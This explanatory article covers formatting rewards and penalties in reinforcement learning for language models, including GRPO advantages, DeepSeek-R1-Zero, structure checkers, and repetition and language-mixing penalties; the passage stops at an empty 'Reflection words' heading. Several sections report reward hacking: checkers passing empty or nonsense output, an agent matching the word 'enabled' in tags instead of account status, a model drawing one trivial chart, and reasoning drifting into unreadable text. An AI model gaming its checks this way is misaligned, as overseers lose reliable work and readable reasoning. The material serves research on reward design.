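# Formatting rewards and penalties on degenerate output in language model training: when they improve readability and when they distort the objective

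## What formatting rewards are and why training uses them

A formatting reward is a score that a language model's output earns during training for its form alone, such as having the required parts in the required order or staying in one language. A format penalty lowers the score for faults in form. Developers use both in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The main score usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, and some models trained this way can solve competition mathematics but write prose that people struggle to follow. Formatting rewards and penalties are the most direct way to fix this. However, training optimizes for them too, so a badly designed one pushes the model away from the task.

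### The training loop

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. After pretraining on a large body of text, it continues whatever it receives. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then running on into senators, gambling law and calendar trivia. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The model learns the format of an answer along with its content because it is trained on every token of the response.

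Reinforcement learning works on whole responses and needs no example to imitate. The version most relevant here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In each round, the model, called the policy, produces several complete outputs, or rollouts, for each prompt. A checker gives each rollout a numerical score by comparing its final answer with a known solution or running its code against tests. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the next round starts from the adjusted policy.

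"Better" needs a yardstick. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If r is a rollout's reward, μ the mean reward of its group and σ the group's standard deviation, the rollout's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

Yamani works through an example with the prompt "2 + 2 × 6" and eight rollouts in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, a chapter of a Hugging Face course. Four rollouts give the right answer, 14, and earn a reward of 1, while the other four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each right rollout and −1 for each wrong one. GRPO applies that advantage to every token of the rollout, so a right answer raises the probability of the text before it, whether or not that text is clear. If all eight rollouts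 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Bay and Yearick (2026) put the share of such groups at 44 per cent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

Yamani's own figures differ (0.53 for the deviation and ±0.94 for the advantages) because papers do not all use the same formula for the standard deviation. The population version divides the sum of squared differences by the number of rollouts, G, and the sample version divides it by G − 1. Bay and Yearick give the population formula. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) converts rewards of 0 and 1 in a group of two into −0.7071 and 0.7071, which implies the sample version, since the population version would give −1 and +1. Switching from population to sample multiplies every advantage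 in a group by √((G − 1)/G), so it never changes an advantage's sign. The advantages below all use the population version.

Many recipes add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. For each of the policy's own rollouts, the algorithm subtracts the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the policy. The average of these differences estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer multiplies this estimate by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward. The penalty is large where the policy favours text that the reference model considers improbable, so it acts as a general guard on readability without specifying any formatting rules. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF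 Book), Lambert lists repeated text, switched languages and excess special characters as things models produce when optimisation goes too far.

Training recipes now often omit the KL penalty. Lambert, in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, have none. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's own group found that a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. Lambert adds that rewards based on checked answers are much harder to over-optimise than the scores of a learned reward model, which is part of why developers feel able to drop the penalty. However, checking the answer does not constrain the rest of the output.

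In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding only correct answers puts no upper limit on language drift, the movement of a model's wording away from ordinary human usage. Their proof uses the fact that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected reward is its probability of reaching the right answer, summed over every chain of thought it might write before answering. Two policies that are right equally often therefore get the same expected reward, whether they reason in English or in a private code. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because its examples lie at a fixed distance from human language and training pulls the model towards them.

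The theorem describes what the reward permits, but a given training run may drift very little. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, drift appeared on tasks that the starting model could not already do, where the policy had to find new behaviour rather than improve existing behaviour. Drift also occurs in deployed systems. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning that the evaluation group METR found in OpenAI's GPT-5, in which the line "Ear illusions." appears shortly before the final code.

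### Degenerate output

Output is degenerate when it fails as text or as a response, whatever the task. There are four kinds, and this invented prompt can illustrate all of them: "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How many minutes does the journey take? Put your working after the word Reasoning and your result after the word Answer." The correct result is 155.

Garbled output is not language, or only in fragments:

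```
Reasoning: 14 onto ;; spanwise the-minus 45 forge ]] hence tick
Answer: 155
```

Repetitive output goes round in a loop:

```
Reasoning: We need the minutes. We need the minutes. We need the
minutes. We need the minutes. We need the minutes. We need the
```

Copied output hands the prompt back:

```
Reasoning: A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45.
Answer: How many minutes does the journey take?
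```

Structurally invalid output lacks the required parts, however good it is otherwise:

```
From 14:10 to 16:10 is two hours, and 35 minutes remain.
The journey takes 155 minutes.
```

Mixing languages is a borderline case of degenerate output. Sullivan and Koller doubt that switching between languages always counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. A chain of thought half in English and half in Chinese may be fine for a reader who knows both.

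The garbled example earns full marks for accuracy and the structurally invalid one is easy to follow, so "good output" covers several things that come apart. Output is parseable if a program can split it into the required parts. It is readable if a person who knows the language and the subject can follow it, which is a matter of degree. It is correct if it does the task. Each of these outputs for the train question has one property and lacks the other two:

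| Output | Parseable | Readable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: tick onto ;; 16 spanwise. Answer: 90 | yes | no | no |
| The two times are an hour and a half apart, so the journey takes 90 minutes. | no | yes | no |
| 16:45 ]] minus-onto forge 155 ;; min | no | no | yes |

In the last row, a patient person would find the 155, but a program that looks for the word "Answer" would find nothing and mark the output wrong. A checker has to locate an answer before it can mark it. This step is called answer extraction, and because of it an accuracy reward nearly always includes a small format requirement. When a model's accuracy rises early in training, part of the rise may come from the model putting its answers where the program looks.

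### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek made format rewards familiar in January 2025, when it described a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. They prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.

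*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two rewards, both computed by fixed rules. The accuracy reward compared the model's final answer with the known one or ran its code against test cases. To make the final answer checkable, the model had to write it in a set place, such as a box. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between tags, and the two rewards were added together "with the same weight". The stated purpose of the tags was to make the reasoning easier to interpret and to analyse later. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature* that September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately limited their constraints to structure so that they could watch the model develop without biasing it towards any particular content.

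During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its output also showed what the paper calls "poor readability and language mixing", sometimes using English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek traces the mixing to the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage mixing, because any text between the tags satisfied the format term. The KL penalty did little to reduce it. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it moved over 10,400 steps.

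R1-Zero learned to use its tags reliably, but this did not give it a general grasp of form. On IF-Eval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, Guo and colleagues report 46.6 per cent for R1-Zero and 83.3 per cent for its successor, DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero's low score is unsurprising, since it had no other training in following instructions, but it suggests that rewarding one pair of tags teaches a model little about following other instructions.

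To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning and later added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. An intermediate model from the first stage scored 71.7 per cent on IF-Eval but only 59.0 per cent on AIME. Later stages brought the AIME score back up to 79.8 per cent. The early drop may be weak evidence that readability itself hurts performance, since Guo and colleagues attribute it to the small number of examples.

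### How a format term goes wrong

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the intended objective stalls or gets worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe how this happens even when the checker stays the same. Let p be the share of outputs that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are bad. The share of good outputs is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 and q from 0.1 to 0.5, average reward rises by 60%, but the share of good outputs falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

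A format term can cause this because its checker accepts bad output. A program that looks for two labels will pass the first row of the table above, so a policy that produces nonsense more easily than sense loses no reward for doing so. R1-Zero was a mild case, if the aim of the tags was reasoning that people could interpret. Its accuracy did not suffer, but the tag check accepted chains of thought that did not meet that aim. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect such errors from the training record alone (the prompts, the outputs and the checker's marks), because the record looks the same whether the accepted outputs are good or bad. Someone has to read a sample of the accepted outputs or mark them with an independent test.

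A format reward can also do harm when its checker is always right, because it can outweigh the reward for correct answers. Suppose a policy sometimes works through hard questions at length and sometimes guesses briefly. When it works at length, it gets 40 per cent of answers right, but it runs out of room so often that only half its outputs have a valid structure. When it guesses, it is right 10 per cent of the time and its structure is always valid. If correctness and format have a weight of 1 each, working at length earns an average reward of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and guessing earns 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training favours guessing. If the format weight is cut to 0.2, the averages become 0.5 and 0.3, and training favours working at length.

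In practice, the size of the weight only partly determines the outcome. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights, and that even a large difference in weights does not always prevent this. Format is usually the easy objective, because a policy can learn to write two labels long before it can learn to write a correct solution between them.

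## Checking that output has a valid structure

A structure checker is an ordinary program that scores a rollout. It can match the text against a pattern, parse it as data or run it as code. Each method accepts some output that the designer did not want.

### Writing the check

Pattern matching is the simplest method. For the train question above, a designer could use this regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns:

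```
^Reasoning:.*\nAnswer:.*$
```

If the dot also matches line breaks, the pattern accepts any output that opens with "Reasoning:" and has a later line starting with "Answer:". Because `.*` matches any amount of text, including none, an output containing only the two labels passes. A rollout with two answer lines, one giving 90 and the other 155, also passes. Its score then depends on the answer extractor. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the extractor and got scores from 54.59 to 90.37 per cent for identical outputs.

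*CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on clinical decisions for hospital patients, uses a pattern of this kind and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It handles empty sections by setting the separate content score to zero when the reasoning or the answer is missing. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trains models to write problem-solving programs, instead counts the blocks and requires exactly one of reasoning and one of code, in the right order.

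Parsing is a stricter check. JSON is a common format for data with named fields, and a schema lists the fields (keys) an output must have and the type of value each must hold. For the train question, a schema might require a text field called "reasoning" and a whole number called "minutes". A parser rejects output with a missing bracket, and the schema check rejects "about two hours" as a value for "minutes" but accepts 90.

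The parser and the schema check catch different faults. Hu and Wu (2025) showed this in *RL-Struct* by training a small model to write recipes as JSON. With a reward for each check, 92.1 per cent of outputs parsed and 89.7 per cent had the right structure. Without the reward for required keys, 90.5 per cent parsed but only 45.6 per cent had the right structure, because the model left out fields such as the cooking steps. Without the reward for parsing, 68.3 per cent parsed and 85.2 per cent had the right structure. Since more outputs had the "right structure" than parsed, the structural measure must not require parsing. Hu and Wu's key reward doesn't require it either, since it looks for the key names anywhere in the text.

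Running the output catches faults that a parser cannot detect, such as a database query that names a column the database does not have. A checker can also run a tool call, in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments, in a sandbox with a time limit and record whether it fails. However, a call that runs may still do the wrong thing. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) relays a case from the e-commerce company Shopify, whose agent had to select customers with an enabled account. The agent learned to search the customers' tags for the word "enabled" instead of checking the account status field.

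A checker can also reject good output. The same article describes a dataset of 4,822 military press releases in which 197 entries spell the Afghan province of Paktia as "paktya". A model that writes the usual spelling is marked wrong on those entries unless the checker treats the two spellings as equal.

### All-or-nothing and partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward is given only when the output passes every check. Partial credit rewards output that passes some of them, which gives a policy that rarely passes them all a signal to learn from, but it also rewards unusable output. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives 1 for JSON that satisfies the schema, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing or mistyped keys, and 0 for anything else. An empty pair of braces is valid JSON, so it scores 0.5. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) averages four checks: whether the output parses after automatic repair,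 whether it parses without repair, whether the required fields have the right types, and whether there are any undeclared fields. Empty braces pass at least three of these, but another rule gives zero to any output without its main content.

A reward can also score the overlap between the expected keys and the actual ones. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) divides the number of keys the two sets share by the number of distinct keys across the two sets. An output with three of four expected keys and one invented key scores 3/5. Filler text can pass every check of this kind, so the framework also uses a language model judge, which is told to ignore the formatting and score whether the content follows from the prompt.

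Small rewards for valid structure can add up. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. It adds 0.5 each for having all the tags, following the expected structure and containing a number, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. A wrong answer in perfect form therefore earns 1.7 out of a possible 3.7. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) uses a smaller reward for structure in database queries, giving 1.0 for the right result, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result and 0 for one that fails. A policy can still earn the 0.2 every time by writing a trivial query.

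Experiments have given conflicting results on whether all-or-nothing or graded rewards work better. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) found that an all-or-nothing reward for tool calls beat one that gave 0.2 for the reasoning format and another 0.2 for the right function name, and attributes this to less reward hacking. *SEVA* (2026) got better results from a graded reward when training a model to check facts against sources. After 350 steps with an all-or-nothing reward, about 72 per cent of outputs had the right format, no more than after supervised fine-tuning, while a graded reward brought the figure to 100 per cent.

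The difference probably depends on how often the policy initially earns full marks. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) scored the same 6,000 rollouts, in 1,000 groups of six, with several reward formulas. A pass-or-fail formula gave a positive score to only 21 rollouts, so at least 979 groups contained no success. A linear formula gave a positive score to 62.2 per cent of the rollouts. These scores measured content, but the same problem arises with a format check that almost no output passes.

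A single all-or-nothing reward for both format and accuracy doesn't show which of the two was wrong. *Think Twice* (2025) trained a model to judge other models' answers and got its best results from a binary reward for correctness with a separate format check. Without the check, a wrong judgement and a badly formatted one received the same penalty, and the model learned more slowly.

### When a penalty has anything to teach

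GRPO learns only from reward differences between rollouts in the same group, so a format penalty can teach validity only when a group contains both valid and invalid rollouts. If each rollout is independently invalid with probability p, a group of eight contains both kinds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

| Share of outputs that are invalid | Groups with at least one invalid | Groups with both kinds |
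|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% | 94% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 57% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 8% |

A penalty for invalid structure therefore has little effect when faults are very rare or when nearly every output has them. If nearly every output is faulty, the policy needs partial credit or some examples of valid output first.

The average rate of invalid output, p, can be misleading because the rate varies between prompts. If 30 per cent of prompts always produce invalid output and the rest never do, p is 0.3, but no group contains both valid and invalid output. Counting mixed groups directly avoids this problem and takes only a few lines of code.

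### A penalty of −1 against a score of 0

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) tested whether invalid output should be penalized or just given zero reward. The models turned written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts in BPMN, a standard notation. They wrote each chart as JSON, which a program translated into BPMN. A chart was valid if the JSON parsed, the resulting BPMN met the official schema, and the chart contained at least two elements such as tasks or events.

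The reward for a valid chart was the mean of three scores, each between 0 and 1. The syntactic score was based on 16 rules of the notation, such as the rule that every split in the flow must have a matching join. The pragmatic score was based on 15 measures of how easy the chart is to read, and the semantic score on seven measures of its similarity to a reference chart. The reward for an invalid chart was −1 in one version and 0 in the other.

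Rombach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,552 examples, then trained them on the same data with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way, using four rollouts per prompt. They tested on 105 new descriptions, with one output for each. The quality scores below are averages over valid outputs only.

| Model | Training | Valid, of 105 | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic |
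|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | examples only | 36 | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 |
| Llama | invalid = −1 | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Llama | invalid = 0 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 |
| Qwen | examples only | 78 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 |
| Qwen | invalid = −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Qwen | invalid = 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |

Llama showed no statistically significant differences between a penalty of −1 and no penalty (0), while Qwen differed significantly on all three quality scores. Without the penalty, Qwen's syntactic score had a standard deviation of only 0.002 because the model drew almost the same small chart for every description. That chart met about 12 of the 16 rules and scored very well on simplicity.

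Rombach and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that Llama rarely produced invalid output after fine-tuning, so there was nothing to penalise, but their own table shows that 66 per cent of its outputs were invalid at that point, against 26 per cent of Qwen's. If each model was equally likely to produce an invalid chart on every prompt, about 80 per cent of Llama's first groups of four and 69 per cent of Qwen's would have contained both valid and invalid charts.

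A better explanation for Llama is that a score of 0 is already a penalty when valid charts score well above 0. In a group with three valid charts at 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 and one invalid chart, the invalid chart's advantage is −1.73 whether it scores 0 or −1, because the lower score also raises the standard deviation that GSPO divides by. However, scoring it −1 instead of 0 shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid charts from 0.12 to 0.05.

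Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty preserved variety in Qwen's charts because different processes need different charts to be valid. But the validity check never compares the chart with the description, so one simple chart can pass for every process. The near-uniform charts were valid slightly more often than the varied ones, yet they scored lower on the reward that produced them. With invalid output counted as 0, they averaged 0.746 on the test descriptions, while the policy trained with the penalty averaged 0.762. Without the penalty, Qwen seems to have settled on an easy solution that wasn't the best one. The penalty may have helped by making the differences between valid charts matter less in training, which would weaken the pull towards simple charts, but nobody has tested this.

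The 0.138 gap in syntactic score between Qwen's two penalty settings could also be due to chance, because each setting was trained only once. Rombach and colleagues also trained Llama with two mathematically identical implementations of the −1 reward. The two gave syntactic scores of 0.926 and 0.869 when training started from the fine-tuned Llama, and 0.664 and 0.839 when it started from Llama without fine-tuning. The second gap, 0.175, is larger than Qwen's. The significance tests do not address this, because they measure variation between descriptions, not between runs. However, the syntactic score of Qwen without fine-tuning also fell when the penalty was absent, from 0.875 to 0.784. The effect on Qwen may well be real, but the study is weak evidence that a reward of −1 teaches validity better than a reward of 0.

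### Penalties for early answers and misplaced reasoning

A check can also cover where the content sits. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, worked with multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The prompt asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and a letter inside another. Some outputs used the reasoning section only to state the answer, for example that the most appropriate treatment was ketotifen eye drops. Others put long reasoning before the reasoning section opened. Their reward charges for both:

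R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × misplaced reasoning

The correctness score is +1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published definition doesn't specify a score for a right answer in the wrong format.

To detect early answers, a separate model converts the reasoning section and a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is" into vectors that represent their meaning. If the section is similar enough to any phrase, the penalty equals the similarity. This comparison ignores the order of the text, so short but genuine reasoning that ends in a conclusion may also trigger the penalty. The check for misplaced reasoning counts the words before the reasoning section and applies a fixed penalty if the count exceeds a limit. It does not cover text after the section closes.

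Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from the MedQA dataset. They tested the models on 200 other MedQA questions and 200 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The violation rate is the share of outputs with either fault.

| Model and test | Violations: original | Fine-tuned, no penalties | With penalties | Accuracy: original | Fine-tuned, no penalties | With penalties |
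|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedQA | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama, MedQA | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Qwen improved a lot and lost no accuracy. Llama had few violations on MedQA to begin with, and on the unfamiliar questions it did slightly worse on both measures, by ten questions or fewer.

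The penalty for early answers probably contributed little, because in a separate comparison with different detection thresholds, early answers made up at most 1 per cent of outputs even without the penalties. Misplaced reasoning fell from 13 to 2 per cent in that comparison when the penalties were used. All these rates come from the same detectors that were used to apply the penalties in training, so a model that had only learned to avoid the listed phrases would also have low rates. Some independent evidence comes from fifteen people without clinical training, who made 150 comparisons. They preferred the penalty-trained Llama 74 times and the original Llama 25 times, and chose both or neither in the rest. However, the original model had no fine-tuning, so the preference may have little to do with the penalties.

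### Supervised examples and constrained decoding

A designer can often get valid structure without a reward. The obvious first step is supervised fine-tuning, which mainly requires a set of well-formed examples. Fine-tuning may not be enough alone: after training on 1,552 examples, Llama produced only 36 valid charts out of 105. It can still improve the results of later training. When trained with the −1 penalty, Llama reached a syntactic score of 0.926 with fine-tuning first and 0.664 without it. Fine-tuning first did not significantly improve Qwen's syntactic score, and Qwen's semantic score was lower with it (0.567 against 0.601), perhaps because imitating the examples narrowed the range of charts it tried.

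Constrained decoding enforces the structure while the model writes. At each step, a program sets the probability of every token the grammar forbids to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. Every finished output then fits the grammar, but an output that hits the length limit may be incomplete. Fitting the grammar doesn't guarantee that the content is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of "wrong answer, valid schema", especially in models under 3 billion parameters, where following a rigid schema can take up much of the model's capacity.

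Researchers disagree about whether the constraint itself makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it cannot if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows the right answer. The constraint divides the probability of that answer by the product of the Z values at each step, which is never more than 1. If the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and the product is 0.8, the constrained probability is 0.50. They count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so part of the gain comes from answers being easier to extract. They also accept that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt.

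In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy loss from structured output to the prompt. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format such as JSON or LaTeX lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing the format lowered it by 1.6. Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when only asked for a format. Verma concludes the opposite, that the loss comes from the decoder and not from the request for a format.

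*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile these results, in which the distortion depends on how much probability the model already assigns to valid continuations. The constraint has almost no effect on a model that would have written the format anyway, but it forces other models to produce text to which they assign low probability. Valid continuations become more probable if the model first writes an unconstrained draft and the constraint applies only to a second version. This method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 15.24 to 39.0 per cent under a strict JSON format.

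Nguyen and colleagues found that following the draft with a second pass nearly doubles the number of tokens, whereas reasoning freely and switching the constraint on for the final answer added fewer than 15. The speed of constrained decoding is less of a problem than it was. Hu and Wu measured a roughly sixfold slowdown in 2025 and gave it as a reason to train with rewards instead. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a newer system that wrote 31 per cent of tokens without running the model and was 1.18 to 1.28 times as fast as the standard constrained decoder on the same laptop.

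If training rollouts use constrained decoding, all finished outputs are valid. A format penalty can't distinguish between them, so the reward has to measure content. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains models to write well under a grammar, using a frozen reference model to score how likely the output is given the input and how likely the input is given the output. This training raised results by an average of 9.8 points over constrained decoding alone. When used alone, each score favoured a different kind of degenerate output that the grammar still accepted.

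## Penalising garbled text, repetition and mixed languages

A structure check ignores the words between the labels, so nonsense passes if its labels are right. Designers therefore add checks on the text itself. The simplest ones count repeated words or identify the language. They use little enough compute to run on every rollout, but they can't distinguish a fault from a legitimate use of the same pattern.

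### Repetition

A common penalty measures the share of three-word sequences (trigrams) that repeat earlier ones. If a text contains N trigrams and D of them are distinct, the penalty is

penalty = −(1 − D/N)

This invented sentence has 22 words and therefore 20 trigrams:

```
The train leaves the station at 14:10 and so, because the train
leaves the station at 14:10, it arrives by about 16:45.
```

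The phrase "the train leaves the station at 14:10" occurs twice, which repeats five trigrams. That leaves 15 distinct trigrams out of 20, so the penalty is −(1 − 15/20) = −0.25. The earlier "We need the minutes" loop has 4 distinct trigrams out of 21, so its penalty is −0.81.

The penalty also depends on length. Long texts reuse ordinary phrases such as "the number of", so D/N tends to fall as a text grows, even if nothing is wrong with it. The longer of two sound rollouts for the same prompt will usually get a larger penalty. A loop in a long rollout can also get only a small penalty. For example, 1,000 distinct trigrams followed by 100 repeats give a penalty of only 0.09.

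Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, used a more elaborate penalty when they trained two small models to reason in German, French, Italian or Spanish. It adds up three kinds of repetition:

- loops, in which a sequence of one to five tokens repeats back to back (the program looks for the longest sequences first, to avoid counting a loop twice);
- token flooding, in which one token makes up more than 15 per cent of the text, with a charge that grows quadratically;
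- four or more identical characters in a row.

The program divides the total by √T, where T is the number of tokens, and caps the result at 1. The penalty has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer.

Dividing by the square root of the rollout's length is a compromise between ignoring length and averaging over it. If the loops in a 400-token rollout add up to 10, the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. In a 1,600-token rollout, the same loops give a penalty of 10/40 = 0.25, but four times as many give 40/40 = 1. The penalty therefore falls with length for a single lapse and rises with length for a fault that persists throughout the text.

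The loop count only covers back-to-back repeats, so it does not penalise ordinary phrases that recur across a long solution. The other two counts are easier to trigger by accident, since a table can be full of vertical bars and rows of dashes, and the number 10000 contains four identical digits. The trigram penalty can also penalise legitimate text that repeats itself, such as a song with a refrain, a program with several similar lines, or an essay that quotes a sentence and then discusses it phrase by phrase.

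Each method also misses some loops. The five-token limit is too short to catch a ten-word sentence that repeats forever, though the trigram penalty would catch it. Neither method catches a model that keeps making the same point in new words without repeating a trigram, as in "The journey takes 155 minutes. So the trip lasts 155 minutes. Thus travel time is 155 minutes."

Gurgurov and colleagues added a check based on file compression when they cleaned their training data. Compression programs shorten repeated passages, so a text that shrinks enormously is probably looping, however long the repeated passage is. The researchers removed texts of at least 200 tokens that shrank 18-fold or more, and any text with 30 identical tokens in a row. These limits are much looser than those in the reward, which makes sense because the filter discards a whole example, while the reward only subtracts a fraction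 of a point.

### Mixed languages

The language reward in ReasonXL comes from fastText, a small classifier that scores how likely a passage is to be in a given language. The program scores the reasoning and the rest of the output separately and combines them:

language score = 0.6 × reasoning score + 0.4 × output score

A rollout that reasons in English and then answers in German scores about 0.4 when German is the target. With a weight of 0.2, it earns 0.08 instead of the full 0.2. Both models originally reasoned entirely in English. Supervised fine-tuning raised the target language's share to between 72.5 and 96.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100 per cent for both models in all four languages, though its effect on accuracy differed by language. The 100 per cent figure also comes from fastText, so it shows that the policy's output passed the classifier.

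A classifier that gives one score to a whole passage can miss a few Chinese words in a long German one. It can also mark down good German that contains a lot of code, formulas or quotations. Gurgurov and colleagues' data filter strips out code, formulas and web addresses before identifying the language. It also keeps examples whose prompt asks for another language, because it would otherwise delete every translation exercise. Their description of the reward mentions only the removal of boxed answers. That probably did little harm in their training, which used mathematics problems, but a reward for general use would need the same exemptions as the filter.

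*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied a much stricter rule when training with a reward model, a model that predicts which responses people prefer. If the prompt is purely English and the response contains any non-English tokens, in its reasoning or its answer, the response gets a score 10 below the lowest in the batch. This always ranks mixed-language responses last, which a constant penalty might not do because the reward model's scores have no fixed range.

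The rule also changes how the policy learns from the other responses. Suppose a group has seven English responses, with scores from 1.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.5, and an eighth that mixes languages. If the lowest score in the batch is −2, the mixed response gets −12.

| Response | Advantage if the mixed response keeps a score of 2.5 | Advantage under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best English response | 1.60 | 0.68 |
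| Worst English response | −1.60 | 0.06 |
| Mixed response | 0.00 | −2.60 |

Under the rule, training very slightly reinforces the worst English response, because it is still far better than the new average. If all eight responses mix languages, the model learns nothing from the group.

A single foreign character triggers the penalty, so the rule catches stray words that a passage-level classifier overlooks. However, the published rule has no exemption for legitimate uses. The prompt "How do you say good morning in Japanese?" is entirely in English, but a good answer contains Japanese and would be penalised. The rule also does not apply to prompts in other languages, so a French question can get a half-English answer without penalty.

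### Garbled text

Some garbled text is easy to detect. The ReasonXL filter removes texts that contain the symbol that software shows for a character it can't decode, or the strings of odd letters produced by reading a file in the wrong encoding. It also removes examples whose reasoning or answer is at least 60 per cent capitals, a fault that the translation model introduced. The capitals fault affected 5.42 per cent of the German translations but only 0.005 per cent of the English originals.

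Gurgurov and colleagues also ran all their filters on the originals, which is a good way to estimate false alarms. Of the originals, 97.2 per cent passed every check, compared with about 77 per cent of the translations. If the originals were sound, the filters wrongly rejected fewer than 3 in 100 of them. A designer could test a garble penalty on known good text in the same way before training with it.

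Garbling made of real words is harder to detect. One option is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the text's T tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 0.25, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of 0.001. A penalty for high perplexity would catch a string like "14 onto ;; spanwise the-minus", but it would also penalise unusual names, tables of measurements, old quotations and code in a rare programming language. It would not catch loops, because each repeat makes the next one easier to predict and lowers the perplexity.

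Text that a model predicts badly may still be clear to a person, and the reverse. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) makes this point about perplexity and related measures in its study of a notation written for models with no regard for human readers. The KL penalty has a similar weakness because it also relies on the probabilities a model assigns to the text.

### Reflection words

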